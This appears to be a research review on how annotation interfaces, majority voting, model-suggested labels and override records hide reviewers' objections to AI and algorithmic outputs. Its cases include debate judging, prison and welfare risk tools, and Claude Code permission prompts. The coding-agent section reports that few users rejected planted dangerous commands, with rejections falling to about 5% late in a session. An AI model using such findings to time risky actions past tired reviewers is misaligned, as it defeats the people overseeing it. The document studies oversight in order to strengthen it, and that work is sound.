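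In all these experiments with people, judges gave their final answer by choosing between two options or dividing a probability between them. They could not use this answer to reject both options, say that the question was badly put, or complain about how the debate was run.

Suppose a judge decides 100 debates. In 80 of them one answer is right, and in the other 20 both are wrong. She realises this in 12 of the 20 but has to choose one anyway. The record contains 100 verdicts and none of her 12 objections. If developers train on those verdicts, they will reward 12 answers that the judge knew were wrong. Better arguments would not help in those 12 debates, because she has already seen the problem.

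The experiments can't measure this loss, because the researchers wrote questions that were supposed to have exactly one right answer. A judge might still disagree that a question had only one. One of the general questions in Carro and colleagues' experiment was whether 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. Someone who thought the answer depended on whether miniature organs count would still have had to choose, and the researchers would have classed her as well informed or mistaken based on her choice. No outside experts had checked the researchers' statements.

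A judge's choice of answer is also a poor measure of what she thought of each argument. Recchia and colleagues told the participants who read both arguments that both might be flawed, and that finding a problem with one did not prove the other answer right. But the researchers calculated accuracy from how participants divided probability between the two answers. A judge who gave each answer 50% might have found both arguments equally good, found both worthless, or not understood either. Participants also wrote down how they reached their conclusions, and the researchers used these notes to study the cases in which people were right and the model's direct answer was wrong. Without such notes, a judge who chose an answer because of something she already knew would seem to have been persuaded by the argument for it.

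Asking judges how confident they are recovers some of the information that a verdict alone leaves out. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but this excluded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts. An organiser could send the uncertain cases to someone else. However, a judge who is sure that both answers are wrong may not know what number to give, and the organiser could not tell from a low number that the judge had rejected both.

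A "neither" option would let a judge reject both answers, though some judges would use it to avoid difficult choices. The same trade-off arises in annotation forms that force a choice between two labels. A text box would let the judge say what was wrong. Rahman and colleagues asked their judges for a written justification and let them raise problems during the debate, so a judge could record an objection to both answers. But the judge still had to call the claim true or false, and the objection would count only if somebody read the justification before using the verdict.

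## Experiments on annotation interfaces

An annotator filling in a form usually sees only the item and perhaps a model's suggestion, whereas a debate judge hears a case against each answer.

### From a judgement to a stored label

Most labelling projects follow roughly these steps:

1. The organiser writes guidelines that define the labels.
2. An annotator sees an item, such as a chatbot's answer, somewhere in a sequence of other items. The form may show a pre-annotation, which is a label proposed by a model.
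3. She picks one of the labels on offer.
4. The organiser combines the labels that several people gave the item, often by majority vote.
5. Developers train a model on the combined labels, or treat them as the correct answers when they test one.

Suppose five annotators check an AI system's advice about taking two medicines together. Three mark it "safe", but two notice that it ignores kidney disease and mark it "unsafe". The organiser stores only the majority label, "safe", so anyone who opens the dataset later cannot distinguish this advice from advice that all five approved.

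Majority voting can also magnify small changes in what people say. If each of five annotators has a 40% chance of marking a flawed answer "unsafe", independently of the others, at least three of them will do so 32% of the time. If a suggested label of "safe" lowers each person's chance to 30%, a majority will do so only 16% of the time. The label then reduces individual "unsafe" votes by a quarter and majority "unsafe" verdicts by nearly half. Majority voting is more reliable when the flaw is obvious. If each annotator has an 80% chance of marking the answer "unsafe", a majority will do so 94% of the time.

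*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which assesses how language researchers report their annotation, lists other ways organisers settle disagreements: an expert decides, a third annotator breaks ties, annotators discuss until they agree, votes are weighted by reliability, or all the labels are kept as a distribution. Of these, only the distribution keeps Dan and Eve's answer in the final data.

In *EditScore* (2025), two experts discussed each set of edited images before ranking them. Full agreement on one criterion improved by 12% compared with independent labelling, which the paper treats as a reduction in noise. Rankings from a single pair matched the majority vote of the whole expert pool more than 97% of the time, so the pairs don't seem to have developed their own standards, as the grant panels did. But a comparison with the majority can't show what happened to minority views.

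### Suggested labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested what happens when annotators review a model's labels on questions of interpretation. They hired 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the experiment used 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators could give each quote any of 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus", or none. Five people labelled each quote.

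A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw labels from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- text below the quote, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same text, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- labels already highlighted in the form

The researchers measured how many of GPT-4's suggested labels the annotators also gave. The ranges in the table cover the three formats.

| Annotators who had to give the label | No suggestions shown | Suggestions shown |
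|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Pre-highlighting produced the 38% figure. Telling people the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the effect, since the majority figure was at least 81% in every format.

Annotators took longer with the suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per quote) than without them (54 seconds), although the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions' quality. Assisted annotators felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed simple test questions about as often as the control group, so they were still reading the quotes.

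Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels to score GPT-4. They used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of a model's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of correct labels that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose GPT-4 gives a label to 20 quotes and the annotators also give it to 20, with 8 quotes in common. Precision and recall are both 0.4, so F1 is 0.4. If the annotators read GPT-4's suggestions first and 16 of their 20 quotes then match, F1 rises to 0.8, although GPT-4's labels haven't changed.

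In the experiment, GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the assisted labels were treated as correct. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it was graded against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who tested either model this way would greatly overestimate how well it matched people's independent judgement.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about New Yorkers. By majority vote, annotators working unaided gave the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, while those who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text gave it to 19. A health department counting people's motives for vaccination would have ranked this one last of the three in its group using the unaided labels, but joint second using the labels made with suggestions.

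### Conformity or fewer mistakes?

Agreement can also rise because people make fewer errors. Someone choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may remind them of it. If each of five annotators notices a fitting label 60% of the time, all five choose it 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If suggestions raise that rate to 82%, all five choose it 37% of the time. These figures are close to the measured rise in unanimity, although the example is too simple to reproduce the majority figures as well. Nobody in the example has given up an opinion, but unanimity would rise in the same way if the label did not fit and people accepted it because they trusted the model.

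Schroeder and colleagues can't separate these explanations because no expert had established which labels were right. Each annotator also worked in only one condition, so we don't know what an assisted annotator would have answered alone. Even the control group may have had some help from AI. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) cites a study in which 33–46% of crowdworkers used language models for writing tasks.

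GPT-4's labels matched Llama's (F1 of 0.62) better than either model's matched the unaided crowd's, which suggests that the models interpret the labels differently from people. Annotators who adopt a model's suggestions may also adopt its interpretation of the labels. For "health education and support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 when annotators saw its suggestions. Either people had missed most of the quotes about health education without them, or the suggestions changed what people took the label to mean.

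### Video labels that kept their variety

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) found less evidence of lost disagreement. Its 18 volunteers labelled ambiguous surveillance-style videos, marking when each event began and ended, what it was, and whether it was normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five with a model's suggested segments and labels, giving 180 sessions on 30 videos.

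Suggestions cut the average time by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds. Agreement between pairs of annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is roughly chance level and 1 means identical annotations. Much of the added agreement was in timing, as the spread of start times fell by 27% and the spread of end times by 42%.

The variety of labels hardly changed. Gutiérrez and colleagues measured it with entropy, which is zero when every label is the same and grows as people use more labels more evenly. Entropy fell from 1.18 to 1.17 for event names and from 0.64 to 0.60 for the normal-or-abnormal label.

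This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they pooled the labels from all moments in a video before calculating entropy. Suppose two annotators agree that the first half of a video is normal and the second half abnormal. Half of their labels are "normal". If one annotator instead marked the whole video normal and the other marked it all abnormal, they would disagree throughout, but half of their labels would still be "normal" and the entropy would be the same. Disagreement about particular moments could therefore disappear without changing this measure.

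The record of edits is more reassuring. Annotators accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and relabelled half of them, but they deleted none. An annotator who corrects an event's name and timing still accepts that there was an event worth marking, and someone starting from a blank timeline might not have marked one there.

The two experiments measured different things, which may explain much of the contrast. Schroeder and colleagues counted how often people's labels matched the suggestions, while Gutiérrez and colleagues measured how varied the labels were. Annotators could copy every suggestion without reducing variety if the model suggested varied labels. The results for quotes also came from majority votes, which can magnify a shift in individual answers.

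The tasks differed too. An annotator can accept a suggested tag unchanged, but usually has to adjust the edges of a suggested video segment, which means looking at the video again. Drawing segments by hand is also slow, which is probably why suggestions saved time on videos but not on quotes.

A pilot of this size can detect a large average effect, such as the estimated 23% saving in time (95% confidence interval 12% to 33%), but it can't show that minority views survived. On average, only three people labelled each video with AI suggestions. If one annotator in ten would hold an unusual view of a video, a group of three includes nobody with that view 73% of the time (0.9³), with or without AI. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to rule out the suppression of minority labels.

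*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports an even smaller trial, in which two annotators judged the sentiment and emotional effect of short texts. Their agreement with each other and with the model was between 70% and 80% when they could see the model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly when the researchers hid the labels, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. That may have been a sensible way to save time, but results from two people can't show how others would respond to the same labels.

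### When objecting takes more work

Researchers need a task with known answers to find out whether suggestions cause or prevent errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used such a task with 2,784 people. Each participant checked ten figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables from the companies' reports. The form presented each figure as the AI's answer, but the researchers had chosen the figures and planted errors in some.

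Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure "incorrect", while the rest also had to type the right one. The extra step led people to object less often, so they let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, a difference that was not significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent. The number of objections alone would have made the second form seem worse, but comparing only accuracy would have hidden the increase in missed errors, which could be the more serious kind of mistake.

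Some participants may have spotted an error and clicked "correct" to avoid the typing, which would be a withheld objection in the strict sense. Others may have had a vague suspicion and dropped it when they couldn't find a better figure. Beck and colleagues did not ask participants what they privately thought, so we can't determine from the experiment how common each case was.

Many errors went unnoticed for reasons that had little to do with the form. Participants corrected 82% of figures with a misspelling, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of figures that broke a rule about which emissions to count. People who viewed AI and automation favourably missed more errors than sceptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no consistent difference.

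Shared suggestions also make agreement weaker evidence that a label is correct, as in the advertisement portal. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's errors were more systematic with pre-annotation than without it. If five people make unrelated slips, a majority vote will usually remove them, but it won't remove a mistake that all five copied from the same suggestion.

### Ties, "both bad" and comments

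Many forms ask which of two AI answers is better. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, voters can also choose "tie" or "both are bad". Judges in the debate experiments lacked the second option. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters chose "both are bad" 17.0% of the time and "tie" 18.7%.

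Chen and colleagues also found that, for pairs of models that had stayed the same, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The increase came almost entirely from votes that would earlier have gone to one of the answers. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote.

In their model, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls short of her standard:

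max(quality of A, quality of B) < standard

If a voter's standards rise, she rejects both answers more often but needn't change her mind about which is better. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. A form that only asked for the better answer would probably have missed people's growing dissatisfaction. However, nobody randomly removed the button for rejecting both answers, so we don't know what voters would have done without it. Some might have picked the less bad answer, and others might have left without voting.

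Draws are harder to interpret. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of votes in which 30–40% were draws. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions, and on highly objective ones, as on others, while the gap between the models' ratings made little difference. Rating systems normally treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally good, but ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 1–3%.

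*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found, by contrast, that ties were much more common between closely matched models. The results may conflict because it measured closeness by the votes between two particular models, whereas Tang and colleagues used each model's overall rating. A tie could mean that the voter thought both answers were excellent, saw no difference, or didn't care. An organiser who also counts "both are bad" votes as ties is treating an objection to both answers as evidence that the models are equal.

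Some forms combine different objections in a single option. The annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could choose "Both bad / cannot judge", so someone who knows that both answers are wrong and someone who can't follow either would leave the same record. Splitting this into two options would distinguish these cases.

Other forms leave objections out on purpose. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), people compared two screen designs on a four-point scale with no neutral answer and were told to treat flawed screens as starting points they would need to fix. That makes sense for learning someone's taste, but a person who found both designs unusable couldn't say so on the scale.

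A reviewer who rates two answers can object to both, for example by giving them one and two points out of five. If she only picked the better answer, her choice would be the same as if she had rated them four and five. But people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which compared the two methods for aesthetic judgements, annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators agreed more when they chose between two items.

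The annotators differed in how often they chose ties, though, from never to 25.7% of their answers. Those who chose ties more often agreed less with the consensus, and the paper suggests that they were obscuring real differences in quality. But people who sincerely saw no difference would produce the same pattern. *SoliReward* (2025) points out that forcing people to break ties adds noise, but that it is hard to define how similar two outputs must be to count as tied.

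An annotation form can ask for both ratings and preferences. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people rated AI responses on sliders, then chose one response or a tie, and could add a comment. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes how to check whether ratings and preferences are consistent, by converting each pair of ratings into a preference and comparing it with the one annotators stated.

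Much of this evidence comes from existing votes or from a single form, so it can't show how the same people would have answered with different options. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a more direct test. Separate groups use six interfaces, some of which don't let people say they are indifferent between options. The paper focuses mainly on how well an optimisation system performs with their answers, not on whether people withhold objections.

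Written reasons can be useful beyond the item they concern. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for experts to improve the guidelines that language models follow when labelling tutoring sessions. Experts edited a model's proposed changes, answered a model's questions, or labelled difficult cases and explained their reasons. A model then turned the answers or reasons into new guidelines.

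Guidelines based on labels and reasons worked best. Models that followed them matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for guidelines that experts had spent six months developing. This suggests that organisers can learn more by asking experts for a judgement and a reason than by asking them to correct a machine's draft. Anchoring on the draft might partly explain this, but the three methods also gave the model different kinds of information.

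### The order of items and questions

An annotator's last few items can affect their next label. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found this in three datasets in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*. In rating tasks, a poor item can lower or raise the next item's score. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported becoming more sensitive to objectivity after several very subjective texts in a row, and giving the next texts lower subjectivity scores. The paper cites Beck and colleagues (2024) as evidence of similar effects in labels for hate speech and offensive language.

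By the same logic, a reviewer who has just read five terrible answers may let a mediocre one pass. If every reviewer sees the items in the same order, they may all let it pass, and their agreement will look like good evidence. Randomising the order for each reviewer prevents this shared bias, but some reviewers will then object while others won't, and the organiser may mistake this effect of the order for a difference of opinion.

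The order in which people see AI outputs doesn't always affect how they judge them. On Chatbot Arena, seeing strong models in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three answers either all correct or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how people judged the next seven.

The layout of questions can also matter. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports an earlier experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and offensive language. With both questions on one screen, they labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. With the questions on separate screens, the figures for one of the two orders were 39.3% and 33.8%. Whether someone objects to a borderline tweet could therefore depend on which question came first.

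### Keeping disagreement in the data

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to store each annotator's label under a pseudonym, along with any suggestion they saw and the order in which they saw the items. Developers can calculate a majority label from these records later, whereas storing only the majority label would lose the individual answers.

They can also train a model on all five answers. If q is the probability that the model gives to "safe", training on the majority label minimises −ln q, which pushes q toward 100%. Training on the split of three to two minimises

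−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest when q is 60%. Researchers call the split a soft label. A model trained this way learns that people disagree about such advice, but not that the objectors were worried about kidney disease.

Xu and Jurgens describe three broad families of methods that use individual labels:

- Some assume that each item has one true label and estimate how reliable each annotator is. They can side with a reliable minority, but they treat any remaining disagreement as error.
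- Others train a separate predictor for each annotator, so a model can learn that Eve tends to object where Ann doesn't.
- A third family represents each annotator by a list of numbers, which works better with thousands of annotators who each label only a few items. One such method, jury learning, predicts individual votes and lets developers choose whose views make up the "jury".

Some disagreement deserves less care because it doesn't reflect a considered opinion. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four tasks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests that people may have no real preference about routine answers or greetings. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) distinguishes two kinds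 of disagreement about the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a southern African language. Annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" throughout the project, which the paper attributes to indirect criticism that is hard to classify. In later batches they confused all the labels more often, which looks more like careless work.

Disagreement is more likely to be informative when it increases with the difficulty of the text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 people labelled texts on which language models had either largely agreed or largely disagreed. People also disagreed more with one another on the ambiguous texts, where the models had disagreed. An organiser could learn more by showing some items to the same annotator twice. If the annotator marks a piece of medical advice "unsafe" both times, the first answer was probably not a slip. But *Boundaries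 Agree, Labels Do Not* argues that even an expert who changes her label may be recording a second legitimate reading, which is lost when organisers combine annotators' labels into one answer.

Organisers can also design a form to bring out differences. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people labelled items after answering questions about their relevant life experience, and 44 labelled items without those questions. Average entropy per item was 2.05 bits in the first group and 1.88 in the second, roughly equivalent to answers spread evenly over 4.1 and 3.7 labels. The first group also rated the items as more harmful. The extra questions may have helped people voice objections they already had, or led them to form new ones. They also lengthened the median session from 44 to 51 minutes.

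Someone still has to decide what to do when annotators disagree. For medical advice, an organiser could send any item with two "unsafe" labels to a pharmacist, even if three annotators approved it. This would produce more false alarms than a majority vote, but Dan and Eve's objection would reach someone who could act on it.

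## Override records and reviewers' own accounts

Logs from an AI system in use can show how often people reject its output. Unlike most experiments, these records cover real decisions, but they rarely show whether the output was right or what the reviewer privately thought.

### Three explanations for a 2% override rate

Suppose reviewers override 20 of a system's 1,000 outputs. The table gives three invented situations that would produce this figure, assuming every objection is justified.

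| | The system is accurate | Reviewers miss errors | Reviewers keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Private objections | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Voicing rate | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Flawed outputs accepted | 0 | 180 | 180 |

Multiplying the rates, as in the comparison of channels A and B, gives 2% in all three columns (0.02 × 1 × 1, 0.20 × 0.10 × 1 and 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20).

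If an organiser had experts recheck a random sample of accepted outputs, they would find no flawed outputs in the first situation and about 18 in every 100 in the other two. To tell those two apart, she would have to ask reviewers confidentially about outputs they had accepted. In the third situation, reviewers would admit that they had privately objected to about 8% of these outputs (80 of 980). She would also need to check the overrides, because reviewers who wrongly rejected 20 sound outputs would produce the same 2% override rate.

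### Poland's job centres

In 2014, Poland's public employment service began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the software used 24 facts about each person, some from an interview, and that the clerk could accept or refuse the result. Early statistics suggest that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases.

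Mostly, clerks lacked the time to consider the decisions in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Lack of time may keep a clerk from forming an objection at all, while fear of a supervisor may lead her to withhold one. AlgorithmWatch does not say how many cases each reason explains.

Near-perfect accuracy is unlikely to explain why clerks accepted the results. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. But these are the views of job centres, not individual clerks, and a job centre could dislike the system for restricting people's help even if it sorted them correctly. The third group was offered very little in practice, and it contained 33% of the unemployed, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research.

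The log may also have missed objections that clerks acted on before the software gave its result. When clerks asked what was keeping someone out of work, they had to match the answer to one of 22 options. A clerk who thought the software would put the person in the wrong group could have picked a different option. AlgorithmWatch reports that decisions were sometimes adjusted to suit the unemployed person, but it doesn't say how. Any adjustment made this way would appear in the log as agreement with the software.

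People outside the job centres objected more openly. The state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and Poland's human rights commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system used. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

### Catalonia's prisons

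The RisCanvi tool estimates, among other things, the risk that a prisoner in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff interview prisoners every six months and assess up to 43 risk factors, which a formula turns into a low, medium or high rating. About 100 "validators" then decide whether the rating fits the information. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a justice official says that the rating matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more".

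This is an official's spoken estimate, with no dates or number of cases, so it is weaker evidence than a log. Some agreement is also to be expected, because the formula uses the staff's own assessments. If a psychologist reports that a prisoner is violent and has no support outside, her colleague will probably expect a high rating with or without the formula.

The tool may also change people's decisions. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied it, finds that it is about as accurate as human experts but tends to be more lenient. If validators would also be stricter without the tool, their 95% agreement with it suggests that some have moved toward its rating, though they may still believe the rating they approve.

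We can't infer from the tool's accuracy how often validators should have objected. In an official study from 2014, more than four in five of the people it predicted would reoffend did not. But even a high-risk prisoner may not reoffend, so a validator who accepted the rating was not necessarily wrong. Reviewers who check code for a missing refund can much more easily find out whether they were right.

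Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, writes that staff seem to accept the result by default in most cases. *El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish-language legal study of RisCanvi and another risk tool, concludes that human oversight is ineffective in practice. It relies on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents, which can't show whether validators kept objections to themselves.

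RisCanvi remains in use. Euronews (2024) reported that an audit by the Spanish firm Dribia had found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, but that the tool had failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who were violent in prison were likely to reoffend. An experienced validator might notice this pattern, but only if she looked beyond the rating. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that the Catalan government planned to update the tool that year. It also reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. An agreement rate leaves out such cases because there was no current rating to reject.

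### Supervisor approval in Allegheny County

Staff override the Allegheny Family Screening Tool far more often, even though objecting to it takes more work. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the tool since August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The tool uses public records about the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or higher, the default is to investigate, and a call screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report instead.

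Three sources give different override rates for these flagged reports:

- De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used records up to December 2017. Staff investigated 66% of flagged reports, so they overrode 34% of the flags.
- Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an agreement rate of 61% from December 2016 to November 2018, which means that staff overrode 39%.
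- A research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites an earlier study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter.

These rates cover only the reports with the highest scores, while Poland's 1% covers every decision, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the rates show that reviewers sometimes dissent even under a demanding procedure.

It is harder to tell how many objections the approval rule prevented. Before the tool existed, staff investigated 58% of the reports it would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But the county introduced the scores and the approval rule together, so some of the increase could have come from better information about the families.

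The rule also makes it easier for a screener to act on the belief that the tool has missed a danger than on the belief that it has flagged a family unnecessarily. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that the tool recommends closing some low-risk reports, but staff can investigate them without a supervisor's explicit approval. The county may prefer this, since a missed danger can be worse than a needless visit, but the override records will then understate how often screeners think a family was flagged unnecessarily.

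A software fault miscalculated some of the information behind the scores, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues used this to test whether staff noticed errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the others.

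Staff were less successful at overriding unnecessary flags. They investigated 57% of the reports that the fault had wrongly flagged, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because a report below the threshold could still deserve attention. The approval rule could also have discouraged overrides, but the records don't show what screeners privately thought.

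De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff caught errors partly because they could still hear the caller's account and look at the original records. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone who reviews an AI system's summary without seeing the source is less likely to notice a mistake, even if the form makes it easy to object.

Researchers who observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors found more direct evidence of withheld objections. Some said they sometimes followed the tool against their own judgement. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges in its summary that some felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. Staff had to write an explanation each time they overrode a high-risk flag, and they doubted that anyone used it. They also knew that an analytics team met monthly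 to discuss how often they overrode the tool.

So staff can record many objections and still leave others unvoiced. We can't estimate how many from the interviews, because nobody compared what staff privately thought about each report with the decision they recorded. The interviews do suggest that monitoring overrides can discourage staff from making them. If staff think the county has an acceptable rate in mind, they start to manage the rate, and the county learns less from it about the tool.

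The tool is still in use, and the county has revised the model and the rules several times. Screeners who see a high-risk notice no longer see the score behind it. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap in investigation rates between reports involving Black children and those involving white children narrowed by 3.3 percentage points after the tool's introduction. The change was concentrated among high-risk reports, where the default applies, so more overrides would not necessarily have made decisions fairer.

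### Permission prompts in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. The user can approve or reject the command with little effort and has no supervisor to satisfy. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

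The contrast makes it unlikely that users are simply too polite to object to the agent. A user sees a plan when she is already deciding what she wants, and she may reject it because she prefers another approach, not because she has found a mistake. A permission prompt interrupts her work for approval of one command, which is probably safe. We would expect a high approval rate if most commands are harmless, but also if users have stopped reading them.

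Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would reject a clearly dangerous command. The researchers replaced the text of one prompt in each session with such a command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline fits habit better than fear, since objecting to the fiftieth prompt is no riskier than objecting to the first. Most of the testers who approved the command probably never formed an objection. However, they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so some may have noticed the danger and not cared. Anthropic does not report whether anyone asked them.

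The overall rejection rate is also a poor measure of how well users catch dangerous commands when those commands are rare. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, users who caught all of them, instead of the 13.6% caught in the test, would raise the rejection rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The 97% figure also excludes prompts that users have turned off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off permission prompts for shell commands. The remaining prompts may go disproportionately to users who are more cautious or haven't yet changed the settings.

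Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The developer Simon Willison agrees that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the check still misses 11%. The check became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans in August 2026. In October the company announced that it would extend the check to most Claude apps, whose users will then have fewer chances to reject a command before it runs.

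Users who let an agent run without manual approval can still interrupt it, but they have to be watching and decide to step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone stops it. Experienced users also let the agent run without any manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users.

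Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, with beginners checking each action in advance and experienced users letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, considers the increase less significant, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both interpretations fit the data, which don't show how many turns needed an interruption.

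Many interruptions are not objections either. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons and found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, because they had received enough help. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

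People can also intervene less because they have less to object to, as in the first column of the invented example. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But success on the hardest tasks doesn't show how many errors people missed on the rest.

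### Raters who cannot skip or question a task

Users of a coding agent can usually reject its work without risking their income, but people who label data for a living may not have that freedom. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three labelling platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They examined 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 people, including workers, managers and clients. They found that precarious conditions and economic dependence made workers obey instructions, while interfaces and performance metrics limited their room to interpret the data differently.

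This kind of silence is hard to detect in a dataset. An annotator who thinks a guideline is wrong can still apply it to every item, and her labels will match those of colleagues who think it is right. High agreement would show that the workers followed the instructions, but not that they thought the labels were correct. The interviews come from only two countries, so they can't show how common this silence is across the industry, but they describe a motive for it that students in experiments mostly lack.

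Organisers can also remove an option that raters previously had. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini were no longer allowed to skip prompts outside their expertise. Under earlier guidelines, they were supposed to skip a task if they lacked the necessary expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new ones, they were supposed to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. Google said that the ratings did not directly affect its algorithms.

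Skipping a prompt keeps a rater's guess from becoming a rating, though it doesn't register an objection to the answer. Suppose a rater can't judge the medical content of an answer, so she gives it four out of five for clear writing and adds a note explaining why. If whoever uses the ratings ignores the note, the answer looks as though a competent reviewer approved it. Her rating could still be useful, since a rater without medical training can notice that an answer is confusing or ignores the question. A form with separate ratings for style and accuracy, each with a "can't judge" option, would keep that information without asking her to guess.

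### Surveys about silence in teams

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about what they didn't say. *Exploring the Antecedents and Consequences of AI-Induced Silence* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes a survey of professionals who have taken part in team discussions supported by generative AI. It defines AI-induced silence as "reduced expressive engagement" when AI-generated output enters the discussion.

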